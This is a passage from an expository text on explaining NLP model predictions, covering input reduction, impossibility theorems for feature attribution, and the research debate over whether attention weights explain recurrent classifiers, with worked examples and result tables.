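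In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) conclude from the disagreements that the various definitions of an "important" feature can't all capture the same idea. They contrast these with the definitions of a computable function that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s, which turned out to be equivalent. That equivalence was good evidence that the definitions had captured the informal idea. Bordt and colleagues also compare saliency scores to statistics such as the p-value, which has a precise meaning but which people often misread. They recommend designing explanations to answer specific questions. For example, a counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change to get a different prediction, by giving a similar input that receives a different label.

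Choosing between conflicting maps by intuition is risky, because this tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. In 2022 Neely and colleagues suggested trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, which has this problem. Their 2021 recommendation, to use diagnostic tests of each method, avoids it.

### Input reduction

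In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied the words that saliency methods rank lowest. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly scores every word and removes the lowest-scoring one for as long as the prediction stays the same. One would expect the remaining words to matter most.

In one example, a passage says that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla used the money for experiments in Colorado Springs. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

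When Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest possible versions of the questions in this dataset, the average length fell to 2.3 words. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for people who saw the originals. People preferred these shortened questions to ones cut to the same length at random only 54% of the time.

One explanation is that the scores are at fault, because each describes the effect of a small change while the other words are present and may not predict the effect of many deletions. The scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one supposedly unimportant word. The same can happen in a model that works properly. In the two-word review, "superb" has a leave-one-out score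 of 0 while "fantastic" is present and 1 after "fantastic" is removed, a dependence that a single heat map can't show.

Feng and colleagues mainly blame the model's overconfidence. Another passage describes where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. With that word removed, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. A heat map that left "Broncos" unmarked would therefore be accurate and would reveal a defect in the model.

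To test this explanation, they trained the models further to be less certain about shortened inputs. Tesla's question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was 0.52. The average length of a shortened question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's scores on these questions rose from 32 to 52. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Training on randomly shortened inputs instead did not produce these improvements.

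Image classifiers behave similarly. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that some models still made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the rest. Combining several models or hiding random parts of the input during training reduced the problem.

The further training is good evidence for overconfidence because it changed the model but not the scoring method. It doesn't show that the original heat maps were faithful. The one-word question "did" is out-of-distribution, so the model's answer to it is weak evidence of how the model used the full question. The models were also small by current standards, and today's language models may respond differently to such fragments.

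### An impossibility theorem

Testing a method on more examples can't remove every doubt about what its scores mean. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the class of possible models is rich enough, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two functions, each feature's score for the model is the sum of its scores for the two functions. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

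Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show how this can happen:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores from a complete method must add up to this rise, so any such method gives x a score of 1 for both functions. But the slope at the input is 1 for f and −2 for g, so lowering x from 1 to 0.9 reduces f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.17. A positive score from a complete method therefore doesn't show whether a slightly smaller x would lower the output.

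Reading the score more carefully wouldn't help. Suppose a rule uses only the score and returns "the output is rising here" with probability q. It is right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A score of 1 is also compatible with any slope, because every function of the form x + c·x(1 − x) has a score of 1 and a slope of 1 − c at the input. Setting c to 3 gives g.

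The same construction works with many inputs. For integrated gradients and SHAP, adding a function of one feature to the model changes only that feature's score. The added function can be flat near the input and rise or fall elsewhere, so it can give the score any value without affecting how the model responds to small changes in the input.

The result assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with any behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. If only straight lines were possible, a score of 1 would fix the slope at 1. The result also assumes that the question concerns a region that doesn't include the baseline, because completeness does give reliable information about the difference in output between the input and the baseline. With a mask as the baseline, the scores for a film review add up to the effect of masking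 all its words, but they don't determine how the output would change if the reviewer had written "decent" instead of "superb".

### What the worst case says about trained models

The theorem shows that some models in a class are misleading, but not how often training produces one. Experiments suggest that saliency scores can do much better than chance on real models. In the planted-token tests, integrated gradients found the token almost every time with one baseline and dataset, but less than a third of the time with another. A user who sees a single map and hasn't planted the answer can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

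In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a user must know about a model to draw reliable conclusions from an explanation. They start with all the functions that the user considers possible and that match the model's prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what these functions could predict on a sample of other inputs.

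By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope can change right next to the point where it was measured. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Explaining more inputs doesn't help in either case, as long as their number is finite. Both methods become informative if the user knows the model is simple enough. For gradients, this means limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes, and for SHAP it can mean a limit on the tree's depth.

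The one-number example shows why such a limit helps. If the slope never changes faster than a rate β, then

slope at the input ≥ score − β/2

The slope of g changes at a rate of β = 6, so a score of 1 guarantees only that the slope is at least −2. If a user knew that β was below 2, the same score would guarantee that the output was rising, but developers rarely know such a limit for a language model.

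Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. They also say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the related argument that saliency methods can succeed on an ordinary language model, but that standard training does nothing to guarantee it.

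Retraining a model can also change which features are ranked as most important. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a loan application. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing.

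This evidence is mostly about tabular data and importance averaged over a whole dataset. Two models that rely on different features should get different maps, so the evidence also doesn't count against a map of one deployed model. But a developer can't assume that a map made before retraining still describes the model afterward. Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, because integrated gradients has both.

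### Defining the task first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to find out. Users can then often answer the question by running the model many times on suitable inputs, which can outperform more complex saliency methods. In the one-number example, a user who wants to know whether a slightly smaller x would lower the output can run the model at 0.9 and 0.95. The outputs are 0.9 and 0.95 for f but 1.17 and 1.09 for g, which answers the question at those two points.

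For a film review, a precise question might be how often the label would change if the reviewer had used a different adjective. A developer can draw adjectives at random from a list, substitute each one and count how often the label changes. With 400 runs, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If none of 300 runs changes the label, the true rate is probably below 1%. These figures have a precise meaning, though they apply only to this review and the adjectives on the list.

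Direct queries are also open to the out-of-distribution objection unless the altered texts resemble those the model will process in use. A long prompt can also be changed in far too many ways to test them all, but a saliency map can suggest where to start, even if it proves nothing by itself. For example, after LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a developer could delete the message headers from a few hundred posts and count how many labels change.

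## Checking attention weights against other measures of importance

Attention weights add up to 1, so they look like shares of the credit for a prediction. They also require no extra computation, because the model produces them every time it runs. Early results encouraged people to read them as explanations. Researchers first plotted the weights in machine translation, where the weights often linked a translated word to its counterpart in the source sentence.

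If attention weights measure how much each word contributed to a prediction, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent classifiers from 2019 and 2020. These small models read a text word by word and have a single attention layer, so the results don't carry over directly to current language models.

### Jain and Wallace's experiment

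In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on seven classification datasets, four question-answering datasets and one inference dataset, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each model used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state for each position. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and a final layer predicts the answer from that average. In question answering and inference, the attention weights on one text also depend on a second text, such as the question.

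For comparison, they trained models with an averaging encoder, which computes each hidden state from one word's embedding alone.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the size of the change in the output probabilities when a word is removed. Like attention weights, both measures are always zero or positive.

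They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, as explained earlier, compares the order of every pair of words. These invented numbers show how it treats unimportant words:

| | the | movie | is | fantastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Change in output without the word | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Four words make six pairs. The three pairs that include "fantastic" are in the same order in both rows, and the other three are in opposite orders. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, the value expected for unrelated rankings, even though "fantastic" clearly stands out in both rows.

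The table shows the average tau for some of the datasets. A range means that the average differed between the labels.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
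| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Story questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, their agreement was little better than chance. With the averaging encoder, the correlation between attention and gradients was at least 0.65 on every dataset except CNN and SNLI.

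Almost every correlation on IMDB was statistically significant, but this does not mean the correlations were strong. Reviews average 179 words, which is enough to distinguish even a weak correlation from zero.

### Noise from unimportant words

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that disagreement about unimportant words can lower tau, as in the four-word example, but doubt that it explains their results. Such disagreement should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on SNLI. It also wouldn't explain why attention agreed so much better with both measures when the model used an averaging encoder.

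*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead. It compares the sizes of the scores, so small differences between unimportant words have little effect on it. In the four-word example, it is 0.99. For an LSTM on IMDB, the average Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80, which looks very different from a tau of 0.37.

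The two studies used different models and gradient scores, so the choice of statistic may not explain the whole gap. Pearson correlation also has the opposite weakness: a single word with a high score in both maps can produce a high correlation. The results suggest that attention and gradients often agree on the most important words in a film review and disagree about the rest, a possibility Jain and Wallace had left open.

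But noise can't explain all the disagreement. The Pearson correlation was only 0.19 on pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing, and 0.16 on bAbI 2.

### Weights on positions and weights on words

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low correlations. Each hidden state can contain information from every word in the text, but a heat map shows its attention weight on only one word.

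A simplified example shows the effect. Let m_ji be the share of word i in the hidden state at position j. The weight that reaches word i is then

weight on word i = Σ_j a_j m_ji

Suppose a text has two words, and each word's hidden state is 60% that word and 40% the other. If the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first word contributes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of the weighted average and the second contributes 0.42. A heat map of the weights makes the first word look nine times as important, although it contributes only about 1.4 times as much. A real LSTM doesn't mix words in fixed proportions, so the true shares are harder to calculate.

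The results for the averaging encoder fit this explanation, since that encoder doesn't mix words at all. But it is also simpler in other ways, and many measures of importance agree when a model is simple.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained classifiers for product reviews, film reviews and other texts with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder limited to two neighbours on each side of a word, or no encoder. They then gradually removed hidden states from the attention layer, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted label changed.

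With a recurrent encoder and attention over individual words, the label often changed only after a large share of the hidden states had been removed. It changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder, and fewer still with no encoder. This suggests that the recurrent encoder had spread the evidence for the label over many positions. That may not explain the whole difference, because the label also changed sooner in models without an encoder when the removals were random.

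Mohankumar and colleagues kept the recurrent encoder and changed how similar its hidden states were. Similarity matters because if two positions have the same hidden state h, their weighted average is a_1 h + a_2 h = h, whatever the weights are. They measured it with conicity, the average cosine between each of the n hidden states and their mean h̄:

conicity = (1/n) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄)

Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with a penalty for high conicity:

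| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, with penalty | Pearson correlation with gradients, ordinary | Pearson correlation with gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Question pairs | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Agreement rose on every dataset tested except SNLI, and accuracy usually changed little. Because the encoder was still recurrent, this is good evidence that the hidden states contribute to the problem. It is less direct evidence about mixing, because hidden states can differ from one another while each still combines several words.

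Attention to punctuation supports the mixing explanation more directly. Punctuation marks made up 11% of the tokens in a set of Yelp reviews but received 29% of the ordinary model's attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states at punctuation marks may summarise the surrounding text. With the penalty, punctuation's share of attention fell to 3%.

### What low agreement proves

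Low agreement is evidence against attention weights only if the other measures are better guides to what the model used. Jain and Wallace say that they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They still think consistently poor agreement with several measures should make practitioners cautious.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute much of Jain and Wallace's paper but call its correlation experiments convincing. They object to the other experiments, in which Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different weights that gave the same prediction.

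Neely and colleagues question the correlation test itself. They also compared attention with the five saliency methods in their study, using attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table sets the average tau beside the earlier figures for the saliency methods alone:

| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with saliency methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Saliency methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

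For the LSTM, the saliency methods agreed with attention less than they agreed with one another, as Jain and Wallace had also found. For DistilBERT, they agreed with attention slightly more than with one another. If poor agreement were enough to reject a method, at most one of them could be kept. Neely and colleagues conclude that a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, unless one of them is known to be correct.

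Attention may be more reliable than the measures it disagrees with. In retraining tests by Madsen and colleagues, attention in an LSTM usually did better than gradient-based methods, so disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention. But they trained different models from Jain and Wallace, so their results don't show that attention was faithful in Jain and Wallace's models.

The correlation experiment therefore supports the conclusion that, in these recurrent models, users can't assume attention weights will rank words the same way gradients or leave-one-out would. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. A separate test is needed to determine which ranking is more faithful.

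### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that the critics had looked mainly at tasks where attention hardly matters. They compared models trained with ordinary attention to models that gave every position the same weight in both training and testing. The scores are accuracy percentages, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

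| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| Translation (Multi30k), BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 |

They explain the difference by looking at how the model computes each weight. In a task with one text, the score of a position depends only on its own hidden state and on fixed parameters:

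score_i = u · tanh(W h_i + b)

In a task with two texts, it also depends on q, the last hidden state of the other text:

score_i = u · tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)

With one text, the layer therefore scales each hidden state by a number computed largely from that state, although the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Vashishth and colleagues call this a gating unit, a part of the network that turns signals up or down, and conclude that its weights don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone, because a gate still controls how much of each hidden state reaches the final layer. The scores with equal weights are better evidence, since they show that the film-review model can do almost as well without learned weights.

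They also compared how much the output changed when they removed the position with the highest attention weight and when they removed a random position. In tasks with one text, the difference was small even when the weights of the two positions were far apart. The difference was much larger in tasks with two texts and in translation, so by this measure attention agrees with importance when there are two input sequences or when the model generates text.

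Human annotators gave a similar result, judging the three highest-weighted words relevant in 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of story questions. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the model still got 84% of the reviews right but only 24% of the questions. The annotators' judgements measure plausibility, whereas shuffling shows how much the predictions depended on the weights.

The sharp drop on SNLI partly reflects the design of the model. Its final layer receives only the weighted average of the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the second sentence has no effect, and the accuracy of 33.9% is about what a model would get by guessing among three labels. In Neely and colleagues' LSTM, the final layer receives averages of both sentences, and using equal weights reduced accuracy on SNLI only from 80.7%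 to 80.4%.

A large drop therefore shows that information has to pass through the attention layer, but not that the weights rank the words correctly. The correlations also don't follow the same division between tasks. Jain and Wallace's correlations with gradients were about the same on SNLI as on film reviews, and lower on CNN and bAbI 2. Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTM had a lower Pearson correlation on question pairs and on SNLI than on IMDB. The highest weight can have a large effect on the answer even if the other weights don't rank their words by importance.

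How much a model needs attention also doesn't reliably predict how strongly its attention weights correlate with gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried equal attention weights and found that they barely reduced performance on 20 Newsgroups or on AG News, a set of news texts. They argue that such datasets are poor tests of whether attention explains predictions. In Jain and Wallace's study, attention weights correlated least with gradients on 20 Newsgroups, but the correlations on AG News were 0.35 to 0.42, similar to those on datasets where attention mattered more.

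Some later work still holds that the answer depends on the task. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites this work and notes that Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, relied mainly on experiments rather than theory.

### Using saliency methods instead

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observe that researchers often don't state the goal of an explanation or who will use it. In most of the debate, the implied goal is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful.

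Saliency methods are designed for this goal. They usually take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them as the explanation instead.

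Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention weights to gradient-based saliency scores. Computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software, and in Huang and Chan's timings, gradient times input took only about twice as long as attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did, even though translation is where attention maps first looked convincing.

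The argument is a strong reason not to choose attention by default. But a score that takes the whole computation into account can still be inaccurate, as the poor results for some gradient methods show. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular saliency method, and they acknowledge that erasure can produce out-of-distribution inputs and that separate scores for each word can't fully explain a nonlinear model. A developer who follows their advice still has to test the chosen method on the model being explained.

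They also defend studying attention for other purposes. Examining what an attention layer does inside a model is a different task from ranking input words, and other researchers had already identified distinct functions for some attention heads in transformers. Attention can also help people who are not developers. In a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues, people completed a task faster with highlights from attention trained with supervision than with random highlights or highlights from ordinary attention.

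## Changing the attention weights to see whether the prediction changes

Correlations show whether attention ranks words as other measures do. A more direct test of whether attention explains a prediction is to change the weights in a trained model and see whether the prediction changes. If a weight of 0.81 on "fantastic" explains why a model labelled a review positive, moving that weight to other words should change the prediction.

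Most of these experiments use recurrent classifiers with a linear final layer, so their last step is easy to follow by hand. With two labels, the logit is a weighted average of one number per position:

logit = θ · Σ_i a_i h_i = Σ_i a_i (θ · h_i)

Here θ holds the parameters of the final layer, and θ · h_i is the logit the model would produce if position i had all the attention. The second row of this table uses invented numbers:

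| | the | movie | is | fantastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Logit with all attention here | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Every position favours "positive" because a recurrent encoder can carry information about "fantastic" to the other words. The weighted average is 2.93, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.949.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith ran the final part of a model twice, once with its original attention weights and once with some of them set to zero. They rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, because otherwise the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. In the example, zeroing "fantastic" and rescaling gives the other three words weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The probability falls only to 0.933, so the label stays the same.

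They meant this to be an easy test, because it leaves out the encoder and checks only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer.

Their main results come from a model with two attention layers, one that combines words into sentences and one that combines sentences into a document. They removed the sentence with the highest weight and, in a separate test, another sentence chosen at random. The last column shows how often neither removal changed the predicted label.

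| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length in words | Neither removal changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | topic of a question | 10 | 104 | 89.6% |
| IMDB | film rating | 10 | 395 | 84.2% |
| Amazon | product rating | 5 | 73 | 87.1% |
| Yelp | business rating | 5 | 125 | 87.7% |

The attention weights did carry some information. On Yahoo Answers, in 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in only 1.3% of cases. Removing the highest-weighted sentence also usually shifted the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

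Serrano and Smith were surprised that the labels were so stable, since these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. They suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal the topic. With such redundancy, removing one sentence would not change the label however well attention ranked the sentences, so the last column is weak evidence against attention.

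Comparing attention with other rankings is more informative because redundancy affects all of them. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states from the top of each ranking until the label changed. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order. Ranking the states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often needed fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

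The formula for the logit suggests why. A position's contribution to the logit is its attention weight (the first row of the table above) times θ · h_i (the second row). The attention weight alone leaves out θ · h_i, which determines the sign of the contribution. With two labels, the gradient for a position is proportional to θ · h_i, and ranking positions by gradient times attention weight often did best.

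Attention did better in models without an encoder, where it ranked hidden states at least about as well as gradients did. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single state with the most attention also changed the label more often than removing the one the gradient ranked first. Attention was therefore often good at identifying one influential state, but less so at identifying a group of states that together decided the label.

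Serrano and Smith limit their conclusions to text classification. In translation, almost any change to the weights might alter the output, so a changed output would be weak evidence of importance. Serrano and Smith also tested only the last attention layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how later components in larger networks can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Such compensation can't explain the stable labels in Serrano and Smith's models, where only a linear layer follows the attention.

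### Can anyone change one weight alone?

In the example, zeroing "fantastic" also raised the weight on "movie" from 0.11 to 0.58, which makes it hard to say what caused any change in the output. The philosophers of science Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten make a related objection to the whole approach in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (2020). They start from a theory in which a causal explanation requires a "surgical" intervention. Bastings and Filippova summarise this as changing attention while keeping all other variables the same, which they say is impossible in a deep neural network. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention layers can't causally explain text models, although the layers can still support other kinds of explanation.

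That conclusion seems too strong for the models discussed here. A researcher can replace the full set of weights while holding every hidden state fixed, so any change in the output comes from the weights. But a researcher can't change one word's weight alone, because the weights have to add up to 1. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about a single word's weight than against claims about the whole set.

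### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace replaced the full set of weights and kept the hidden states fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and measured how far the output moved, using the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − p′(y)|

With two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. They took the median over the 100 shuffles.

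One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a review that calls a film a waste of time. The model gave it a strongly negative score of 0.01, and the attention map highlighted "waste". Shuffling the attention weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many texts where shuffling the weights had little effect on the output, including some where a single word had a very high weight.

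They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. To compare the original weights α with new weights α̃, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), where m is the average of the two sets:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ Σ_i α_i log(α_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i α̃_i log(α̃_i / m_i)

It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets have no position in common. The search was

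maximise JSD(α, α̃), subject to TVD ≤ ε

with ε set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice they searched for several such sets at once and also rewarded differences between them.

Such a search can succeed, for example, by moving all the attention in "the movie is fantastic" to "movie". The JSD is 0.51, but the probability only changes from 0.949 to 0.948. In the review about the wasted evening, the search put the attention on "was", and the output was still 0.01.

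Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting "waste" is misleading. For a large share of texts, the search found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when one word had a high original weight. The main exception was identifying diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are reliable evidence of the disease and changing the weights often changed a positive prediction.

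Their argument about "waste" and "was" doesn't account for the encoder, which may put information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was". In that case, the model could use the same word under both sets of weights, through different positions. The experiment shows that the prediction doesn't depend on one particular set of weights over positions, but not that it would have been the same without the word "waste".

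Similar hidden states would also make the predictions stable. In the example, the four possible logits lie between 2.0 and 3.0. Any weighted average of them does too, so the probability of "positive" stays between 0.88 and 0.95 whatever the weights are. Bibal and colleagues describe later work that supports this account. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that all the tokens in such models had roughly the same influence on the prediction. When they trained models to keep each hidden state closer to its own word, the attention weights became more faithful.

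Jain and Wallace acknowledge two limits of their search for alternative attention weights. The attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights the search finds, and a text may support more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter base their reply on both points.

### The argument over exclusive explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states and is trained together with the model's other parts. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with ones they chose separately for each text, and didn't show that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore don't consider the new weights equally valid alternative explanations.

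Choosing weights text by text also leaves a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and so 179 weights. To reproduce the prediction exactly, the weights only have to add up to 1 and give the same logit. These two equations leave up to 177 independent ways to vary the weights, though no weight can be negative, so it would be surprising if the search failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that questions about news articles, which have many possible answers, were much harder to manipulate by shuffling.

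They also argue that a second explanation doesn't disprove the first, because attention gives only one possible explanation of a prediction. The review in which either "fantastic" or "superb" is enough for the label supports their point. One map could highlight the first word and another the second, and both would correctly identify sufficient evidence.

Jain and Wallace answer that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, though they accept that someone else might be satisfied with a sufficient one. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a heat map should show. A different map is no problem if the map only has to show enough evidence for the label, but a map that highlights only "fantastic" is incomplete if it has to show everything the model relied on.

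Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accept the exclusivity argument. They agree that if a model can itself produce very different weights for the same prediction, its weights don't explain how the input led to the output. But they object that Jain and Wallace hadn't built such a model.

### Four tests of whether the weights mean anything

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs for tasks with two labels. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

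**Equal weights.** They trained a second version of each model with the same weight on every position.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They left the two news datasets out of the later tests because they considered them poor test cases. This is a sensible way to choose datasets, but it doesn't show that a model with learned weights ignores those weights, because the version with equal weights was trained separately and could learn to predict without relying on attention.

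"Attention is not not Explanation" reports training eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to see how much the attention weights vary without manipulation. The weights stayed fairly similar on SST but varied widely for records of patients without diabetes. The large distances that Jain and Wallace found for those records are therefore less impressive than they first appear. The variation is also a problem for anyone who uses attention maps, since retraining the model could produce a different map for the same record.

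One test freezes the attention weights from one model and uses them in a simpler model. The simpler model has no encoder, so it processes each word in isolation and then averages the results using the frozen weights. If those weights are highest on informative words, the simpler model should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
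| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the gain on SST was tiny. This is good evidence that the learned weights aren't arbitrary. The simple model did much worse with adversarial weights on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB it did worse with them than with equal weights.

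Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for adversarial weights and 0.931 for ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that this dataset has more chronic cases than acute ones and that a few words usually reveal the diagnosis. It was therefore hard to shift the adversarial weights away from those words, and they ended up closer to the original weights than on the other datasets. Equal weights already scored 0.873, which also left less room for a difference.

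The test measures whether the weights mark words that are informative by themselves. It doesn't quite measure whether the LSTM relied on those words, because the scores come from a different model. The LSTM also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so the pattern of weights might itself contain information about the label.

**A trained adversary.** The adversarial weights in the last row come from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, the training minimises

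TVD(p_a, p_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

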